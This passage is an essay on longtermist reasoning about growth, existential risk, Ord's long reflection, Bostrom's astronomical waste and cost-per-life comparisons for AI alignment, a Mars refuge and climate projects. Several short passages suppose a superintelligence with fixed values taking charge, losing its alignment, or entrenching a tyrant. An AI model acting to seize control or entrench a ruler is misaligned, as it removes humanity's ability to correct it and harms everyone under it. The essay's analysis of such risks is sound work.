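They also conclude that slowing all technology down is usually a mistake, because the world then spends longer exposed to existing background risk. A world that returned to the technology of 1924 would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again. In their illustration, a sudden ten-year leap ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

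Thorstad was responding to the 2020 version, in which consumption causes the risk. He objected that technology causes most of the dangers people fear, and that safety research can create new ones. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also be used to aim them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that in their newer model the risk rises with technology. Thorstad's other main objection is that governments don't spend as much on global safety as an ideal planner would, because each would rather leave the cost to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

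They also accept that faster growth may not help against one-off risks. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when it arrives, the total risk is the same whether the technologies arrive quickly or slowly. This is a serious limit if superintelligence is the main danger. At 2 per cent growth, people will be only about a third richer by 2040, which is too little to transform their spending on safety before superintelligence arrives. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI with fixed values might take charge before people understood how much danger they were in.

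### Superintelligence

Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper because the questions it raises would take too long to settle. This is a large omission, since superintelligence is the only candidate that could plausibly end most of the danger within decades. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the risk from superintelligence does not recur every century, because either superintelligence is impossible, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. If people survive, an aligned superintelligence with no rivals might prevent the other catastrophes.

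An aligned superintelligence would bring lasting safety only if it stayed aligned and in power. Suppose it ended every other danger but had a 1 per cent chance per century of losing its alignment or being overthrown. The project in Thorstad's example would then be worth 2*v* instead of 20*v*. A gain of 20*v* requires a superintelligence that fails about once in a thousand centuries, and no human institution has lasted even a tenth of that time. An AI might last much longer because it could check exact copies of its goals against one another, which no institution can do with its founders' intentions, but nobody has run an AI for even a decade.

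An AI that could stop every dangerous project in the world could also keep a tyrant in power forever. That would be an existential catastrophe too by Bostrom's definition, so alignment has to include some protection against misuse by whoever gives the AI its orders.

### Safety, reflection, expansion

Humanity can have lasting safety without reducing risk to zero. *what is existential security* quotes an example from Ord's book *The Precipice*. If humanity reduced the risk of existential catastrophe to 1 per cent per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 and then 0.81, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

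With the same steady fall from a starting risk of 20 per cent, humanity would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. So even if the risk is as high as the people Thorstad criticises believe, humanity could have an almost unlimited future to protect, provided the risk keeps falling. Ord gives two reasons why it might: institutions built now can reduce the risk in many later centuries, and people may eventually run out of dangerous technologies to invent.

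Ord wants humanity to proceed in three phases. It should first reach lasting safety. It should then hold a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future they want before they do anything irreversible. Only then should it try to achieve its full potential, which might include settling the galaxy. A small refuge on Mars could belong to the first phase, but dividing up the solar system or sending settlers to other stars would have to wait.

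Superintelligence is hard to fit into this order. People may need its help to become safe, but to align it fully they would have to know what they want, which they are meant to work out during the reflection. They could avoid this problem by building an AI that prevents catastrophes and leaves the larger choices to them. Its advice might also make the reflection much shorter.

### Why a long delay costs so little

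Ord can put expansion last because of an argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which future people count as much as people alive today. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes ours, has ten trillion stars, and that about ten billion people could live around each. Each second of delay in settling it then means losing more than ten trillion possible lives.

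Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what people could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1 per cent of even one billion years is ten million.

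Galaxies are also moving out of reach as the universe expands. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential this way each year, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about 50 million years of delay. Starting a century earlier would be worth no more than cutting that risk by one in 50 million. A Mars programme is therefore not urgent as a first step to the stars, even for people who care most about reaching them.

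Bostrom's argument also needs the dangerous period to end. In Thorstad's simple model with a constant 20 per cent risk per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth as much as five years of humanity's existence at its present value. An example from Greaves and colleagues also depends on the danger ending. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve a one in a million risk of extinction this century. They assume at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will last a billion years, so the system saves 50 million lives on average, at $400 each. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk every century, the system would save about 25,000 lives, at $800,000 each.

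### Advancing progress or changing where it leads

Bostrom assumed that faster progress is good and argued only that safety is better. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord questions whether faster progress is good at all. He imagines science, the economy, institutions and moral ideas all moving one year ahead of where they would have been, and asks what happens at the end of humanity's history.

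Suppose quality of life is 1 today and will be 10 in humanity's last year, and progress is advanced by one year. If the Sun will destroy humanity on a fixed date, the advance replaces a year at 1 with an extra year at 10, a gain of 9. If humanity will destroy itself with some future invention, the invention also arrives a year sooner, so people lose a year at 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, because the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

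Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful about speed because they concentrate on background risk. A general speed-up could reduce the risk of nuclear war by shortening the time spent with nuclear weapons. But if the danger from AI comes from a single invention, the same speed-up would only make a disaster happen sooner.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. Advancing progress moves the whole curve earlier in time, and the long-run value of doing so depends on what eventually ends human history. Altman's plan to buy more intelligence and energy mainly advances progress, so its value is uncertain for this reason. Alignment research could avoid this uncertainty by changing the direction of progress, which would make the curve longer, or higher if the research improves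 the values that guide the future.

### If mainly people now alive count

Many people don't think that creating extra happy lives is a reason to act, a view Bostrom considered in 2003. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, they would each lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct, which he put on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live that long, they also have a reason to want technology to arrive quickly, and in 2026 he calculated how they should balance speed against safety.

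The case for AI safety is still strong on this view. About eight billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. If that took the whole $300 billion, it would cost less than $4,000 per life. The case no longer depends on what happens in later centuries, so Thorstad's objection does not affect it, but alignment would have to compete with health charities on cost per life saved.

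If we care mainly about people alive today, there is almost no case for a refuge on Mars. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, a Martian city of a million would save at most about one in 8,000 people. Nearly all of the refuge's value lies in the survivors' descendants. A long ban on AI while enhanced children grow up is also less attractive on this view, because many people alive today would die during the wait.

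Giving less weight to people in the far future reduces the value of cooling the Earth and protecting people from heat much less than it reduces the value of the other projects, since many of the benefits arrive within a few decades. These two projects therefore rank higher against the others than they do for somebody who gives equal weight to people a million years from now.

A middle position is that it matters how well future people live but not how many there are. Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who holds this view should still care about the very long run. Extinction would matter less, but a powerful AI with bad values could make life worse for everyone who came later, and so could lasting damage to the climate. On this view, alignment and climate work both keep much of their long-term value, while a refuge on Mars does not.
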